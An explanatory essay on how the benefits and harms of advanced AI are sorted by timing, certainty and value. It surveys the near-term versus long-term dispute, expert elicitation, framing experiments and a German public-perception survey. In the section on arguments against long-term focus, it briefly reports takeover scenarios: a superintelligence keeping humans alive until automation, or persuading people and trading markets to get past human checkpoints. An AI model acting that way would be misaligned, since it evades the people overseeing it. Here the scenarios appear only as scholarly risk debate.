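# How the expected benefits and harms of advanced AI are sorted by time and certainty

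## Time, certainty and value as ways to sort the effects of AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) already affects how people work, study and get their news, and many researchers expect larger changes from systems not yet built. Writers tend to sort these changes by when they will happen, how certain they are to happen, and whether they are good or bad. They usually classify energy use and loss of privacy as near and certain, and superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks) as distant and speculative.

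In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) distinguishes the two research fields by their concerns. He says AI ethics deals with the harms of today's AI: biased systems and their impact on social justice, misinformation built on deepfakes (synthetic but realistic video or audio) and the resulting threats to democracy, intellectual property, privacy, and the energy use and carbon emissions of training and running AI systems. AI safety deals mainly with what happens once AI is capable enough to rival humanity for control, with human extinction as the worst case. Häggström thinks the fields differ mostly in emphasis and that the borders between them are loose.

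Many authors divide the effects of AI into "near-term" and "long-term", terms that combine four separate dimensions. Häggström would rather drop them, because it is strange to call civilisation-changing AI long-term when leading experts think it may arrive this decade. He points out that as late as 2021, forecasters tended to expect it to be decades away. The most ambitious analysis of that period, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020, had a median about thirty years away. By 2024, many estimates had fallen to less than ten years.

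*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article by John-Stewart Gordon and Sven Nyholm, sorts issues by date. It places autonomous vehicles and weapons, machine bias in law, privacy and surveillance in the early 21st century. Mass automation and the moral status of intelligent machines follow from the 2040s to the end of the century. Mass unemployment, space colonisation and the technological singularity, the point at which machines match or overtake human abilities, start in the 2100s. The forecasters Häggström has in mind expect within years an event that Gordon and Nyholm place in the 2100s or later. Time horizons (the periods within which people expect an effect) therefore need dates before anyone can compare them.

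### Eight boxes

Häggström's list contains only harms. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) lists both benefits, such as scientific breakthroughs, an end to all disease, higher growth and less poverty, and harms, such as global catastrophes and regimes that persist for an extremely long time. Including benefits gives three axes (near or far, certain or uncertain, good or bad), which make eight boxes. One familiar effect for each box follows, placed according to how people commonly talk about it, whether or not they are right.

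| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Near and certain | More accurate weather forecasts | Growing electricity use |
| Near and uncertain | Better learning with AI tutors | Elections swayed by deepfakes |
| Far and certain | Greater material wealth | Jobs lost to mass automation |
| Far and uncertain | An end to all disease | Human extinction |

The "far and certain" row was the hardest to fill, since few people call anything decades away certain. Greater wealth is included mainly by analogy with the steam engine and electricity, earlier general-purpose technologies that Clarke and Whittlestone compare to AI. Mass automation is included because Gordon and Nyholm say when it will happen without questioning whether it will.

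"Far" can also refer to how long an effect lasts. Clarke and Whittlestone use "long-term" for impacts that many future generations would feel, and they place the far future roughly a hundred years after the decision to develop or deploy a technology. If a totalitarian regime used AI to entrench itself next year and then held on for centuries, that would count as a long-term impact even though it began soon.

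An effect's valence, whether people judge it good or bad, depends on who is judging and on what the effect leads to. Faster progress in biology could bring new treatments, but Clarke and Whittlestone add that it could also let people with relatively little expertise engineer dangerous pathogens. None of the three axes measures severity, meaning how large a harm would be if it occurred, so an unfair loan rejection and a nuclear war are both classed only as "bad".

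### Effects and capabilities

Superintelligence is a capability rather than an effect, so strictly speaking it does not belong in any of the boxes. A capability is something an AI system can do, while an effect is a change in the world that AI causes. For example, if an AI system can make a convincing fake video of a candidate, that is a capability, and a voter staying at home because of the video is an effect. Everyday lists mix the two, which causes the most trouble on the time axis, because a system may be able to do something years before anyone notices a difference.

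*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) also separates capability from its consequences. It treats capability as potential, with consequences that depend on the organisations, infrastructures, markets and governance arrangements around it. In March 2026 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared the work that AI could in theory do with the work people use it for, and found that actual use covered only a fraction of what was feasible.

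Such gaps close at very different speeds. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, coding assistants reached widespread use among software developers within one to four years of release. Small and medium enterprises, which employ 60% of the world's workers, often lack the expertise, computing infrastructure or money to follow. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how experts disagree about the speed of future change. Those who expect rapid change cite ChatGPT, which had 100 million users within two months of launch, while those who expect slow change cite regulation, liability and the work of reorganising a company. The debate also includes the example of electricity, which was transformative but took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity.

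Forecasting when an effect of AI will occur requires estimating how long it will take for the capability to exist and how much longer until enough people use it for something to change. A forecaster can get the first estimate about right and still be wrong by twenty years about when the effect occurs.

### Two meanings of "certain"

In conversation, "certain" can refer to likelihood or to strength of evidence. Someone who calls AI's electricity use certain and human extinction uncertain could be describing how probable each effect is within a stated period, or how much observation, experiment or theory supports each judgement, whatever the probability.

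In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) drew a similar distinction between "risk", which people can measure, and "uncertainty", which they cannot. In a case of risk, people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics of past experience, as with house fires. In a case of uncertainty, nobody can form such a group because the situation is too nearly unique. The effects of superintelligence fall under uncertainty, because there are no statistics on civilisations that have built one.

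Knight also noticed that people put numbers on both measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty. They express an opinion as "*a* successes in *b* trials" and then regard the fraction *a*/*b* like any other probability. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. An actuary might also give a 3% chance of a flooded basement, but that figure would be based on many records. Knight conceded that this difference doesn't affect how someone acts when facing a single isolated case. It does affect how much new evidence should change the estimate.

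His line has only two sides, but evidence comes in degrees. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses separate scales for confidence and likelihood. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) tells the panel's authors to rate the evidence for a finding (limited, medium or robust) and the degree of agreement about it (low, medium or high). The authors use both ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". The likelihood scale is in percentages.

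| Likelihood term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The likelihood bands are nested, so anything that is very likely is also likely. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically", and they forbid authors to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they do not know. The phrase asserts a probability near a half, and an author who doesn't know enough to claim that should describe the evidence and the agreement instead. Authors should attach a likelihood to an event only where their confidence is high or very high, so the two scales are not wholly independent in use. Where one finding depends on another, authors should rate the two separately.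 This would suit many claims about superintelligence, because whether anyone will build it and what would happen if they did are questions that rest on quite different evidence. The IPCC kept the scheme for its Sixth Assessment Report.

The percentages are there because people interpret words such as "likely" differently. M. Granger Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* reports that members of the executive committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board were asked to put numbers to such words. They were a small group of specialists who knew each other's field, yet their minimum probabilities for "likely" spanned four orders of magnitude, and some members' "likely" overlapped with other members' "not likely".

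Some effects of AI seem likely even though the evidence for them is thin. For example, many people would call it likely that AI is making firms hire fewer young workers in the occupations that use it most. The Anthropic researchers found only suggestive signs of slower hiring, and no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects weaker growth through 2034 for occupations with more exposure, but a projection doesn't show that hiring has already slowed. An author following the climate panel's rules would probably write "limited evidence" here and avoid the word "likely".

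Being killed by a self-driving car is the reverse case. It is extremely unlikely for any one pedestrian on any one day, but nobody doubts that it can happen or has to guess how. As Gordon and Nyholm recount, an experimental car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in March 2018. Its software classified the victim first as "unknown", then as a vehicle and finally as a bicycle, and determined too late that the car should brake. The first person to die while riding in a car under automated control was in a Tesla in "autopilot" mode in May 2016.

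### Asking experts

Most of the distant effects of AI, and some of the near ones, cannot yet be measured. The usual substitute for data is expert elicitation, the structured collection of specialists' judgements. In *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, Knol, Slottje and colleagues (2010) regard the result as a temporary summary of limited knowledge that can serve as a provisional basis for policy until more research is done. AI is an obvious candidate for this method. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points to the lack of historical data on new capabilities and new kinds of failure, and governments have to make decisions before such data exist.

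The structure is there because first answers tend to be bad. Morgan gives the example of a colleague estimating his drive to the airport. The colleague first says the drive could take 45 minutes at most. When asked whether it has ever taken longer, he recalls a 60-minute drive that made him miss his flight, and after more questions he settles on 65. Morgan asks about the extremes first and the best guess last, because people who start from a best guess do not move far enough away from it. Even so, experts' ranges are generally too narrow.

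A Delphi study collects judgments over several anonymous rounds. Participants give ratings and reasons, see what the others wrote, and may revise their answers. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds in late 2025 with 272 AI experts, who rated 24 risks. Anonymity reduces the influence of status and the pressure to conform, and exchanging reasons removes disagreements that arise only because someone misread a definition.

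None of this gives experts knowledge they lack. Morgan's first caution is that somebody must have predictive expertise on the topic, and he grows more doubtful the more an outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave. By that standard, an engineer's estimate of how much power next year's chips will draw is more reliable than anyone's estimate of how deepfakes will affect voters. Good experts are also scarce. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) discussed whether language models could stand in for them, and some were uneasy about using such a new and untested method.

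### Who uses such summaries

Researchers sort the effects of AI by time, certainty and value to decide what to work on. Clarke and Whittlestone sort long-term impacts to identify priority questions for future study. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a field-wide research agenda, recommends tracing how AI-enabled hacking capabilities are likely to affect society. The standard scores for software flaws mostly measure which systems an attacker can break into, rather than the resulting harm to the public.

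According to the same agenda, policymakers could use such work to draw red lines and direct investment. Saeri and colleagues also want to help decision-makers divide limited resources among risks. Timing also matters, because policies made for rapid deployment may be premature and those that assume slow adoption may be too weak, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

For the general public, sorting mostly serves as an introduction to the subject. Gordon and Nyholm put their three periods in the opening paragraph of an encyclopedia article, so newcomers read about them before any argument. But how people divide up the subject also affects who gets to speak about it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the boundaries of a research field influence its priorities and whom outsiders treat as an expert and include in political discussion. If "AI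 safety" covers only catastrophes from future systems, a government may not invite a specialist in bias or surveillance to a hearing on it.

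## The dispute between near-term and long-term concerns

Some researchers who study AI's present harms and some who study future catastrophes think the other group is working on the wrong problem. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2018) calls the two factions "presentists", who want to focus on existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want to focus on the radically transformative AI that might come later. Baum admits this is a generalisation, since some experts want to focus on both.

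### How the two camps formed

According to Baum, the first futurists were pioneers of the field. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good warned that self-improving machines could leave human intelligence far behind, and both he and the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected human-level machines soon. When those predictions failed, most researchers turned to systems for particular tasks, and talking about human-level AI became bad for a researcher's reputation. Such talk revived in the 2010s because deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, began to work well, and because in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how machines smarter than people could cause a catastrophe.

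Presentists soon pushed back. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In the longer interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and that he didn't know how to work on it productively. It's possible to accept only one of these points, since someone who expects superintelligence in five years may still not know what to do about it.

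Ng worried more about jobs. In March 2016 he repeated the Mars comparison and predicted that AI would replace jobs "in the next couple of years" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). That was also a forecast, and it was early at best, since ten years later the Anthropic researchers found no systematic rise in unemployment.

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle the dispute with a survey. He asked 193 fellows of the main American AI association when they thought we would achieve superintelligence, which Bostrom had defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* lists the 80 answers. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni considered anything more than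 25 years away to be beyond the foreseeable horizon, and inferred that most experts didn't see superintelligence as a threat.

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that Etzioni had asked experts when superintelligence would come but not how dangerous it would be. Bostrom had asked about the danger, and more than half of his respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity. His argument depended on what could go wrong once machines outperform the people who set their objectives and on how long it might take to prepare, and he had written that it did not require a breakthrough to be close. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey and was worried anyway. Dafoe and Russell added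 that, by Etzioni's logic, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change too. Etzioni answered that scientists should assess such statements with data, which his survey had supplied.

Dafoe and Russell were right about the logic, because the severity of a harm does not depend on when it happens. The date does affect whether work done now will be useful, which was Ng's second point. Many forecasters have since moved their estimates for superintelligence to well within Etzioni's 25 years, which undermines his argument but does not affect Bostrom's.

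Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the split a mistake. They argued that people focused on the long term should pay attention to the short term, because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could significantly affect what happens later. They thought people focused on the short term could use the other group's forecasting and contingency planning.

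The split has persisted despite such appeals. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords to assign papers and authors to a side. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community, and that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. Yet 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both sides, so people's topics seem to mix more than their co-authors do. The two communities match "near-term" and "long-term" only roughly, because Roytburg and Miller include making models robust under safety, and robustness is a problem for today's systems as well as later ones.

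### Four dimensions in two labels

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, looked at how researchers used the two labels and found four different things mixed together.

| Dimension | "Near-term" end | "Long-term" end |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current AI systems | Much more advanced AI systems |
| Impacts | Immediate effects on society | Effects much further into the future |
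| Certainty | Relatively certain and well understood | Uncertain and speculative |
| Extremity | Effects of any size | Especially large effects |

Each dimension is a spectrum, so an issue can fall anywhere along it. An issue can also be close to the near-term end of one dimension and the long-term end of another, which the two labels don't allow for.

Even a single author can define the two terms along different dimensions. In a 2017 careers guide, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, when AI is much more advanced. Autonomous weapons fit both definitions, because governments already argue about them and better AI would make the problem much bigger.

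Prunkl and Whittlestone think capabilities and impacts are two ways to interpret "near" and "far", while certainty and extremity are closer to motives for choosing what to work on. Ng wanted to work on problems that people understand. The Open Philanthropy Project, a funder, said in 2016 that, all else equal, it cared more about developments that would affect more people more deeply. These two motives conflict because the largest effects people can think of are mostly ones nobody has seen.

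Prunkl and Whittlestone separate the two readings of time with a plot. Capabilities run from current systems on the left to very advanced ones on the right, and impacts run from immediate effects at the bottom to far-future ones at the top. The entries below give a rough picture of the corners. Three come from issues Prunkl and Whittlestone discuss, and the one at the bottom right is only an illustration.

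| | Current AI systems | Much more advanced AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Far-future impacts | Lasting change in privacy norms | A threat to human survival |
| Immediate impacts | Biased algorithms, self-driving car accidents | Mass layoffs in the first year of human-level AI |

The usual two-way split covers only the diagonal from bottom left to top right. Prunkl and Whittlestone put the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of present systems, in the bottom left and Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI across the top. Prunkl and Whittlestone place most of their own work in the upper left because they think others have neglected that area.

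Their best example of an issue that falls between near-term and long-term concerns is privacy norms. AI applications that need a lot of data are already starting to change what people consider normal to collect and share. Someone who sorts by capability would call this near-term and group it with data breaches, because the systems exist. But the change could be permanent. People who grow up under constant monitoring may not miss what their grandparents called private, and firms and governments could build on that for decades. Someone who sorts by impact would then call the issue long-term and group it with superintelligence, with which it has little in common. Sorting by certainty doesn't help either, because the data collection is well documented (a later section covers the evidence) while the permanent change in attitudes is a conjecture. The danger is that neither group of specialists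 studies the slow change, because near-term specialists study the breaches and long-term specialists study machines that nobody has built.

The plot still does not separate the two meanings of "far", starting late and lasting long. A lasting change in privacy norms that begins now appears at the top, beside a threat from superintelligence that may begin late and end quickly.

Prunkl and Whittlestone note that the dimensions are correlated and that studying very large effects may mean accepting speculation. They add that placing an issue on the plot requires assumptions about disputed questions, such as whether advanced AI would threaten human survival at all. The plot also can't show why people's priorities differ. Some think we owe more to people alive today, or to the worst off, and others expect progress to be slow enough to leave time to deal with today's problems first.

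Some disagreements arise because people have different AI systems in mind, and these can persist even when they agree on the facts. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, one respondent said the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk was that those who warn of it are talking only about large language models. Another thought the most pressing current risk was corporations using AI unethically.

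The plot also has room for medium-term concerns. Prunkl and Whittlestone want more work on the next five to ten years, and the University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* suggests five to fifteen. It cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can't predict a technology's effects while it is young, and often can't change them once they are visible. Trends that will develop over a decade or so might be visible enough to plan for and still open to change.

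### The case against long-term focus

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading AI scientists signed it. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues published probably the most careful reply that year, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, in the magazine *Noema*. They object to the words "global priority" but don't want research on extinction to stop.

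They first question how likely extinction is. AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and data centres, so a superintelligence would have good reason to keep people alive until machines had automated the whole economy, including mines and shipping. That would take a long time, and people could intervene at each major step. They then reject the reply that even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs everything else. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that the threat of hell makes belief in God rational however unlikely it is that God exists. If the harm is infinite, any probability above zero gives an infinite result, which leaves no room for reasoned debate. In practice, nobody sets priorities that way, and societies spend relatively little on preventing asteroid impacts even though one could also wipe us out.

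Richards and colleagues conclude that prioritising extinction risk can harm work on known risks, but not the reverse. They argue that attention is limited, since legislatures can pass only so many laws and researchers can study only so many problems. Rules written with superintelligence in mind may also get in the way of other rules. For instance, limits on the open release of models might help prevent a rogue AI, but they could make it harder to promote transparency or prevent monopolies.

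This asymmetry is the weakest part of the essay. If attention is finite, an hour spent on biased hiring software is also an hour not spent on preventing extinction. The claim holds only if fixing present harms also reduces the distant risk. Sometimes it might, as when defences against today's AI-assisted scams would also help against a manipulative superintelligence.

The checkpoints are open to a different objection. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, separate the checkpoints that come before superintelligence from those that come after. They doubt that the later ones would hold, because a system far better than people at planning and persuasion could make money on financial markets and talk people into helping it. The earlier ones are more promising, and they point out that people who fear extinction want to use them too. The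 Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause in AI development, was an attempt to do so. (Uuk works at that institute.)

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, says it takes long-term risks seriously but rejects the way some people reason about them. It mainly criticises longtermism, which it defines as the view that far-future effects should dominate decisions. By this reasoning, for example, a 1% chance of losing ten trillion future lives counts as a loss of 100 billion lives. That is more than ten times the number of people alive today, so it outweighs any present harm, even one that affects everybody.

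Loi and colleagues think the precision is false. The 1% comes from polling experts about something without precedent, which Knight would have classed as uncertainty rather than risk. The calculation also leaves out rights and dignity because nobody knows how to quantify them. The method may also favour dangers with short causal chains, which are easy to model. They find it comparably plausible that human rights violations could weaken democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against existential threats, but this longer chain gets much less attention. They concede that finding out how common this bias is would require empirical research.

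They also object to treating superintelligence as inevitable. Once people assume it is coming, they ask how to align it with human values and stop asking whether anyone should build it.

### The case for attending to extreme outcomes

Baum traces part of the futurist position to the principle that all human lives count equally. On this principle, future lives arguably count too, and there could be far more of them than present ones. Baum finds it ironic that the same principle leads people to oppose racial bias in criminal sentencing and leads some futurists to pass over that bias in favour of long-term issues.

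A 1% chance that AI kills everyone alive today would amount, on average, to about 80 million deaths, so the case for reducing the risk of extinction from AI doesn't depend on trillions of future people. This answers the objection that longtermists rely on inventing enormous future populations, but not the objection that the 1% is a guess.

Dafoe and Russell put more weight on irreversibility and on how badly experts have judged what is impossible. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction. The episode shows that confident dismissal is a poor reason not to prepare, but one anecdote can't show that superintelligence is likely, and many things that experts called impossible have stayed impossible.

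An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University defends looking ahead in more general terms. It argues that anticipation is worthwhile when progress is fast, discoveries could spread through society quickly, outcomes could be very good or very bad, and people have some means of influencing them in advance. AI meets most of these conditions, and a software update can put a new model in front of billions of people. The essay's example of successful anticipation concerns a problem that presentists themselves emphasize. Researchers warned early that careless machine learning would discriminate against minorities and proposed remedies, which kept the harm below what their papers might have led readers to fear.

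That may well be true, but it's hard to check. Nobody can observe what would have happened if those researchers had kept quiet, and the harm would also have been smaller than expected if the warnings had been exaggerated. The essay also disagrees with the futurists on some points. It criticizes much of the theory of extinction risk as too deterministic, much as Loi and colleagues do, and recommends studying plausible extensions of current systems within current institutions.

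### Evaluating risks and the politics of risk

By mid-2023 the argument had become bitter. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) lists five complaints about the extinction statement and the pause letter. Critics said that the risks were speculative and that the warnings diverted attention from real harms, were a way to avoid regulation, kept society from enjoying AI's benefits, and added to the hype.

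Sætra and Danaher point out that companies routinely manage very different risks at the same time. Their example is a chemical producer that may have to deal with spills this year while its carbon-intensive business model becomes untenable over the coming decades. A competent board would plan for both. The standard tool is a risk matrix, which plots likelihood against impact. Sætra and Danaher tentatively put extinction by runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and bias at extremely high likelihood and lower impact. An organisation can tolerate a risk, treat it, transfer it to someone else or terminate the activity that causes it, so someone could acknowledge the extinction warning and decide to tolerate the risk for now.

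Some critics see filling in the matrix as a political act, because choosing which risks to assess favours some people's concerns over others', and discussing a future can make it seem more legitimate. The linguist Emily Bender has said that people worried about extinction are not "natural allies" of those working on present harms. Sætra and Danaher doubt that anyone with this view would take part in agreeing on a matrix. They recommend separating the question of how likely and how bad a given risk is from the question of what follows politically from debating it at all. Someone can suspect a chief executive's motives for bringing up extinction and still think it quite possible, because those motives don't change its probability.

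The separation is useful, but it won't end the argument. The matrix requires an estimate of how likely extinction is, and the two sides disagree most about that estimate.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The charge of distraction dates back to at least 2016, when Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *The New York Times* that worrying about the singularity was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", such as discrimination built into algorithms. Researchers can test this charge, unlike most of the dispute. If people have a fixed amount of worry, hearing that AI could cause extinction should make them worry less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

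For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The treatment groups read five news headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how large the impact would be and, in the second and third experiments, how likely the outcomes were within ten years.

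The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm.

In the second experiment, the existential headlines did seem to distract from immediate harms, lowering their perceived impact by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the result just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. The third experiment repeated the question and found an increase of 0.11 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The earlier drop was probably noise, although one failed replication doesn't rule out a small effect.

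In the third experiment, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and thought the immediate harms were more likely, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reported a compatible result in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They tested campaign messages on 1,063 people, and concern about AI rose when the messages dealt with harms close to home, such as lost jobs and mental health. Several of the researchers work for campaigning organisations, and they want to mobilise the public. If they are right, stories about extinction are not very good at getting attention.

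The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that worry about one thing drives out worry about another. They are weaker evidence about attention, because they used five headlines rather than years of news coverage. Their rating scales also let people raise one concern without lowering another, whereas newspaper editors have limited front-page space and ministers have limited time.

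*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that a survey of the public cannot show what happens to grants and laws. Distraction could affect these without changing anyone's opinion if institutions adopt the narrow, catastrophe-only definition of AI safety that Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn against. They add that such a definition could also let developers talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

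The evidence on legislation consists of a few cases. Swoboda and colleagues note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, and that President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. In Britain, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. In these cases, policymakers do not appear to have neglected present harms. But the cases can't show what they would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction, and Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs.

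As evidence on funding, Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research. That is a lot for a small field, but the sum alone doesn't show that any of it would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. A funder that cares mainly about extinction might have spent it on pandemics instead. Finding out would require tracing what the same donors and agencies supported before they took up AI, and what they cut to fund it.

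## A German survey that maps 71 predictions by likelihood and value

Sætra and Danaher filled in their risk matrix with their own tentative guesses. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University did something similar by surveying the German public. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked 1,100 people to rate 71 predictions about AI, both good and bad, and plotted each prediction by how likely people thought it was and how much they liked it. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025) compared the public's ratings with those of 119 academic AI experts.

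### How the survey worked

Each prediction begins "In 10 years, AI" and ends with a phrase like "raises our standard of living" or "knows my secrets". Brauner and colleagues compiled the list from earlier research and expert workshops. They wanted it to cover the six parts into which the sociologist Niklas Luhmann divided modern society: the economy, law, science, politics, religion and education. To avoid tiring participants, they asked each one to rate a random 15 of the 71 statements on six-point scales.

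| Scale | Lowest point | Highest point |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood within ten years | Will not happen | Will happen |
| Risk to oneself | Low | High |
| Benefit | Useless | Useful |
| Value | Negative | Positive |

The researchers left another scale, for harm to society, out of the analysis because its answers were almost the same as those for personal risk. They converted the six points to scores of −100, −60, −20, +20, +60 and +100. A likelihood score of +60 therefore means that the average answer was the second-highest point on the scale, not that people saw a 60% chance. We can't tell what probability people had in mind, since even Morgan's small group of specialists disagreed about what "likely" meant.

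Half of the public participants finished within 9.8 minutes. In that time they gave 75 ratings and answered questions about their background and personality, which leaves less than eight seconds per rating. Brauner and colleagues accept that they captured quick reactions rather than thorough assessments.

### The four sectors

On the map, value runs from negative on the left to positive on the right, and likelihood runs from unexpected at the bottom to expected at the top. The midlines of the two scales divide the map into four sectors. The table shows the number of statements in each sector and some of the public's scores, with likelihood first and value second.

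| Sector | Statements | Examples (likelihood, value) |
|---|---|---|
| Good and expected (top right) | 11 | Improves our health (+19.7, +23.8); carries out medical diagnoses (+47.0, +16.0); drives cars independently (+68.9, +3.6) |
| Good and unexpected (bottom right) | 5 | Prevents crimes (−5.6, +11.5); is humorous (−18.0, +9.6) |
| Bad and expected (top left) | 32 | Criminals misuse it (+67.7, −66.1); supervises our private life (+55.6, −50.6); destroys many jobs (+45.7, −33.5) |
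| Bad and unexpected (bottom left) | 23 | Decides about our death (−33.3, −51.4); makes political decisions (−17.0, −50.2); is a family member (−43.0, −32.3) |

Brauner and colleagues expect less controversy over predictions that people find either good and likely or bad and unlikely. Nearly half of the statements were rated bad and likely, so by that measure there is much room for disagreement. But the counts depend on which statements the researchers chose, and a list with more medical uses would have put more statements in the good and likely sector. Some statements are also close to the line between two sectors. "Explains its decisions" is in the good and unlikely sector with a likelihood score of −0.1, so a few different answers would have moved it.

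Surprisingly, respondents gave negative value scores to some predictions that sound good by definition. "Increases social justice" scored −38.8 for likelihood and −8.6 for value, and "creates many jobs" scored −30.5 and −4.9, so both count as bad and unexpected. The value question asked people to assume that the prediction had come true. Most Germans probably don't object to justice or jobs, so respondents were probably reacting to the idea of AI providing them, or to AI in general.

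### Why people like or dislike a prediction

The researchers used a regression, which finds the weighted sum of some scores that comes closest to another score, to see how value depends on risk and benefit. For the public's average ratings of the 71 statements, the result is roughly:

value ≈ 1.4 − 0.504 × risk + 0.710 × benefit

When two statements were rated equally beneficial, one rated ten points riskier tended to score about five points lower in value. At equal risk, ten extra points of benefit went with about seven more points of value. Self-driving cars, for example, scored +36.1 for risk and +22.3 for benefit. The formula combining these two effects predicts a value score of −1.0 (1.4 − 18.2 + 15.8), and the actual score was +3.6. Together, risk and benefit explain 96.4% of the variance in value scores across the statements.

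The public's ratings of likelihood and value were not significantly related (the correlation was 0.05). The public thought self-driving cars and criminal misuse of AI were about equally likely, but rated their value 70 points apart. This supports keeping certainty and value on separate axes, since knowing that the public expects something doesn't help predict whether the public wants it. The experts tended to rate the predictions they liked as slightly more likely, with a correlation of 0.27. They may be optimists, or they may know which useful applications are close to working.

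The 96.4% is less impressive than it sounds because risk, benefit and value are closely related ideas. Few people would call something useful and then rate it as negative, and benefit alone had a correlation of 0.90 with value. Psychologists have also long known that people who consider a technology risky tend to consider it useless, even though many technologies, including AI, could be both dangerous and useful. All three scores may partly measure the same general feeling about a prediction.

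The regression also uses average ratings for the 71 predictions rather than the individual answers of the 1,100 participants. Each average combines the answers of a couple of hundred people, so their individual differences largely cancel out. "Controls food production" got a value score of −0.4, which could mean that everybody was nearly indifferent or that half the participants loved the idea and half hated it. The formula would work equally well in both cases, but it would be useless for predicting what any one participant thought.

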